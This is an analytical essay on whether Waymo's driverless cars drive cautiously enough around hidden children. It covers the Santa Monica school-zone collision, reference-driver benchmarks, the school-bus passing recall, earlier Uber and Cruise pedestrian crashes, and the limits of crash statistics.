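Waymo's statement does not name its model, but the description fits NIEON, a simulated driver who is "non-impaired" and has "eyes on the conflict". Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues explain in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* that the Waymo software first drives up to the danger in simulation, and the simulated human then starts from the same position at the same speed.

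The human responds after a delay that depends on how quickly the danger becomes clear. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes this as a straight-line relationship:

response time = c + k × (time when the danger is clear − time of its first sign)

The values of c and k come from human crashes and near-crashes. Changing c is like choosing faster or slower drivers. In the version Scanlon and colleagues describe, the simulated human takes about 0.3 seconds to reach full braking of 8.3 m/s² and can also swerve.

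If Waymo used the model this way for Santa Monica, the modeled human driver also approached at 17 mph. The comparison then tests who reacts better once the girl appears, but not whether a careful driver would have been going more slowly. Scanlon and colleagues, who all worked at Waymo, say that NIEON measures only collision avoidance, which is emergency braking and steering, and not conflict avoidance, which includes keeping to the speed limit and "managing occlusions".

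A calculation shows how much the approach speed matters. Suppose the girl comes into view 5.9 m ahead, the driverless car reacts in 0.3 seconds and a human driver in 0.6 seconds, and both brake at 7 m/s². These values were chosen to reproduce the two impact speeds that Waymo reported. The other rows show what would happen at other approach speeds.

| Approach speed | Driverless car hits her at | Attentive human hits her at |
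|---|---|---|
| 25 mph (40 km/h) | 21 mph | 25 mph |
| 17 mph (27 km/h) | 6 mph | 14 mph |
| 15 mph (24 km/h) | Stops in time | 10 mph |
| 12 mph (19 km/h) | Stops in time | Stops in time |

An attentive human approaching at 12 mph would have avoided hitting the girl, and so would the driverless car at 15 mph. Longer reaction times for both would change some of the figures but not this pattern. The girl came from the car's left and the NTSB places the impact near its right headlight, so she had almost crossed its path. A slower car would also have given her more time to finish crossing.

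The calculation supports Waymo on reaction speed. At the same approach speed, an impact at 6 mph has less than a fifth of the energy of one at 14 mph. NIEON is also a demanding benchmark for reaction speed because it is always attentive, and Scanlon and colleagues say that no such human driver exists. They tested both drivers in 16 dangerous situations based on fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. The Waymo software avoided 12 of the collisions and reduced the estimated risk of serious injury by 93%, while NIEON avoided 10 and reduced the risk by 84%. Sixteen situations are too few to establish a precise difference, but the software had the lower injury risk in every one.

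### Was 17 mph cautious enough?

The car was travelling well below the local speed limit of 25 mph. At 25 mph, even the fast-reacting car in the table would have hit the girl at 21 mph. A human driver who drove at the limit without slowing for the queue would probably have injured her far more seriously.

But a school zone with a 15 mph limit had ended only about 40 feet (12 m) before the point of impact. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* (2026) argues that the car was therefore probably speeding moments earlier. If it was holding a steady 17 mph, it broke the limit, but if it was still accelerating at a gentle 1 m/s² after turning the corner by the school, it could have left the zone at 15 mph or slightly less. The NTSB's preliminary account does not give the car's speed at the boundary.

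This uncertainty also makes it hard to tell whether the car had slowed down for the children. It may have been travelling at 17 mph in a 25 mph zone because it had slowed in anticipation, or because it had recently turned a corner and was still accelerating to 25 mph. The car's speed on the same street at a weekend, with a similar queue but no children, would help to distinguish these explanations.

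In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, Koopman, who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, argues that reaction speed is the wrong standard. He would compare the car with a careful and competent human driver who adjusts to visible risks. A child emerging between vehicles at drop-off is an ordinary event, so he thinks such a driver would slow down before seeing a child. He also questions Waymo's use of the word "suddenly", asking how else a pedestrian could emerge from behind an SUV.

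Koopman acknowledges that outsiders do not know whether the car had adjusted its speed. He assumes it had not, because Waymo would have had every reason to mention an adjustment. His suspicion is reasonable, but the company's silence is much weaker evidence than a speed record would be.

The answer also depends on which human driver the car has to match. Many experienced drivers in the simulator studies did not look past the front of a parked truck, so an average parent might have driven down the street at 17 mph or faster. The Waymo may have been safer than an average driver but less cautious than a careful one.

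Expectations could affect how quickly a human driver reacts, as well as how fast they approach. Waymo (2022) explains that its model measures response time from the moment of surprise, when events differ from what the driver expected. Someone who already suspects that a child may run out needs less evidence before braking. The 14 mph figure could therefore be too high for a prepared driver, even at the same approach speed. Waymo's statement gives no range for different drivers or expectations, only a single figure.

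Local reactions were also divided. Santa Monica Next's *Waymo Says Autonomous System Reduced Impact Speed in Santa Monica Crash* quotes Leonora Camner, a parent and street-safety advocate, who thought more Waymo cars, together with better street design, would make streets safer for children. Teamsters leaders called on California to suspend Waymo's permit. KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* reports that federal records showed one earlier contact between a Waymo and a child.

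### Passing stopped school buses

Flashing red lights and an extended stop arm on an American school bus mean that children may be getting on or off, and the law requires drivers to stop and stay stopped. These signals are an unusually clear precursor, and responding correctly doesn't require estimating the probability that a child is hidden beside the bus.

In October 2025, NHTSA (2025) began investigating Waymo after a media report that one of its cars had failed to stay stopped for such a bus. Waymo gave its explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The software had long included a feature that kept cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. An update that reached most of the fleet in mid-September changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. After the update, a car stopped or stopping for a school bus could wrongly calculate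 that it was blocking the bus and drive on while the bus's lights were still flashing.

So the cars could recognise the bus and begin the right response, then stop because another goal took priority. Better cameras would not have corrected this. Researchers have described a similar gap between representing a hazard and braking for it in experimental driving models, but here the cause was a conflict between two rules of behaviour.

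Waymo updated the software between 5 and 17 November 2025 and formally recalled 3,067 vehicles in December. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. According to the recall report, the sensors and software for detecting and avoiding pedestrians kept working while the cars drove past the buses. These systems protect a child who is visible in time. But a bus, like a van, can hide a child until the last moment, and a stopped car won't hit that child even if its sensors detect nothing.

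The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing school buses. In one, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing, as Claims Journal reports. The district asked Waymo to suspend its service while children were travelling to and from school, according to an email from Topka (2025), an NHTSA official. Waymo refused because it believed its software changes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). But TechCrunch's *Feds ask Waymo about robotaxis repeatedly passing school buses in Austin* reports that at least five of the 19 violations happened after Waymo finished updating the software.

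A later case in Austin had a different cause, a remote assistant's mistake. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a Waymo that stopped for a bus on 12 January 2026, before any other vehicle did. The car then sent a remote assistant in Michigan a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus during the same stop, so the software's first response was better than that of their drivers.

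On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 vehicles to examine whether the recall had solved the problem. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after 17 November 2025, and that the total is not public. Waymo says it has received no citations since March.

The software update may have reduced the rate of incidents even though most of them came after it. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before the update, and roughly nine months of school followed it. If 40 of 100 incidents happened before the update and 60 after, for example, the rate would have fallen from 20 a month to about 7. But repeated violations after a completed recall show that the cars still did not respond reliably to a signal designed to be unmistakable.

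Waymo says its cars are safer than human drivers around school buses, while Koopman says the available data suggest they are perhaps ten times worse. To settle the disagreement, researchers would need to know how many stopped school buses each group encountered as well as how many it passed.

### Two earlier failures with people in view

Two older cases show that a car can also fail to use what its sensors have recorded about a person. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB reported in 2019 that the car's sensors first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The car was then roughly 110 m away, travelling at about 44 mph (71 km/h). With a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and hard braking, it could have stopped in about 34 m.

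The software classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. It used the category to predict her path, and each time the category changed, it stopped using her earlier positions in the prediction. A person moving steadily across the road could therefore look like a series of new objects, some of which the software predicted would stay still. The software also did not allow for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. This was in effect a prior of zero, which the evidence from her movement could not correct. The safety driver, who was supposed to intervene, had been looking at a phone.

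On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car braked but still hit her, then stopped. According to the recall report that Cruise filed with NHTSA the following month, the software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her forward about 20 feet (6 m).

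The car's sensors had recorded her in front of it just before the impact. A person who disappears at the front bumper is probably still there, so the safe response is to stay still until someone has checked. A driver who sees a boy walk behind a van likewise needs to infer that he is probably still there.

The two failures show that detecting someone early is of little use unless the system keeps track of them and allows for what they may do next. They happened years ago, in different companies' software, so they are not evidence of how current cars behave.

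### What the injury statistics can show

Individual collisions are weak evidence of how safe a fleet is overall. Waymo publishes its own comparison of its cars' crash rates with those of human drivers on ordinary streets, and says its cars have fewer crashes that cause injuries. In December 2025, according to TechCrunch, the company said its cars had one-twelfth as many injury crashes involving pedestrians as human drivers. This agrees with a study Waymo researchers published earlier that year in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, which covered 56.7 million miles without a human driver and reported 92% fewer such crashes.

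These are large differences, and distance travelled is the right basis for comparing fleets. But the company that operates the cars also produced the comparison, and choices about the human benchmark affect the result. For example, human drivers don't report every minor collision, so researchers have to estimate how many are missing from the human figures.

The number of crashes matters as well as the number of miles. Suppose the driverless fleet had 3 pedestrian-injury crashes over a distance in which human drivers would have had 36. The fleet would almost certainly be safer than the human benchmark, but the size of the difference would be uncertain. The estimate would be a twelvefold reduction, with a 95% confidence interval from about 4-fold to 58-fold because there were so few crashes.

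Even a precise figure for the total reduction in crashes would not show why the cars hit fewer people. Driverless cars have no driver who might be drunk or looking at a phone, and their sensors cover all directions at once. They react quickly, usually keep to speed limits, and drive only where their operators send them. If fast and constant attention cut crashes by a factor of three, better sensors by a factor of two, and slower speeds and easier routes by another factor of two, the total reduction would be twelvefold even if foresight about hidden pedestrians contributed nothing.

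Such crashes may also be too small a share of the total to reveal a weakness. If a hidden pedestrian were involved in 1 in 20 of the crashes in which human drivers injure pedestrians, a fleet that was no better than people in these cases could still achieve a twelvefold reduction overall by preventing nearly all the others. If the share were 1 in 5, the fleet would have to prevent most crashes with hidden pedestrians too. But it might do so by braking sooner after a pedestrian appeared, as the Waymo in Santa Monica did, without slowing down beforehand.

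The human benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Beating it shows that replacing average human driving with driverless cars would probably reduce injuries, which is a strong argument for using them. But crash totals do not include the cars' speeds near blind spots, so they cannot show whether the cars are as cautious as a careful driver outside a school.

### What developers say about hidden pedestrians

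Waymo's researchers clearly know about the problem, but their work on it does not show what the company's cars do on the road. Engström and several colleagues at Waymo helped build the simulated driver that slows down and moves sideways near a parked vehicle, and Scanlon and colleagues say the best drivers anticipate dangers.

Waymo has also said that its cars use both fast- and slow-thinking AI to predict how other road users will behave (Jones, 2025, *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny*). A system could be good at predicting the next move of a pedestrian in view but poor at estimating whether anyone is behind an SUV.

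In its investigation of the Santa Monica collision, NHTSA asked Waymo how its cars identify school zones and how they detect children and groups of children. It also asked Waymo to explain the decisions that led to the collision. The public copy of Waymo's reply includes these questions but not the answers, so the regulator may know far more than the public about whether the car changed its behaviour because of the school.

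Official tests do not fill this gap. *On Assumptions with Respect to Occlusions in Urban Environments* (2023) examines European tests in which a dummy child emerges from behind parked cars. These tests check whether a vehicle reacts promptly and correctly to an imminent collision, so a car with fast brakes can pass without anticipating anything. European rules for approving driverless vehicles also set the pedestrian's speed at 5 km/h. At that speed, a child takes 1.1 seconds to cross a 1.5 m space between a parked vehicle and the car's path, while a child running at 3 m/s takes half a second.

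In June 2026, Waymo (2026) introduced a newer model of human driving, ReD (Reference Driver), which might make a broader comparison possible. ReD is based on the active-inference model that Schumann, Engström and colleagues tested. Waymo says it can represent how a competent driver anticipates risks and avoids getting into a conflict. The company has released the research code for non-commercial use, so outsiders can examine the model.

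The published tests of ReD involved only visible vehicles, so they do not show that it slows down near a school as a careful person would. To use it for a case like Santa Monica, researchers would have to let the model set the simulated driver's speed from well before the queue. They would also have to choose the probability it uses for a child running out, and compare the resulting speeds with those of careful drivers on similar streets.
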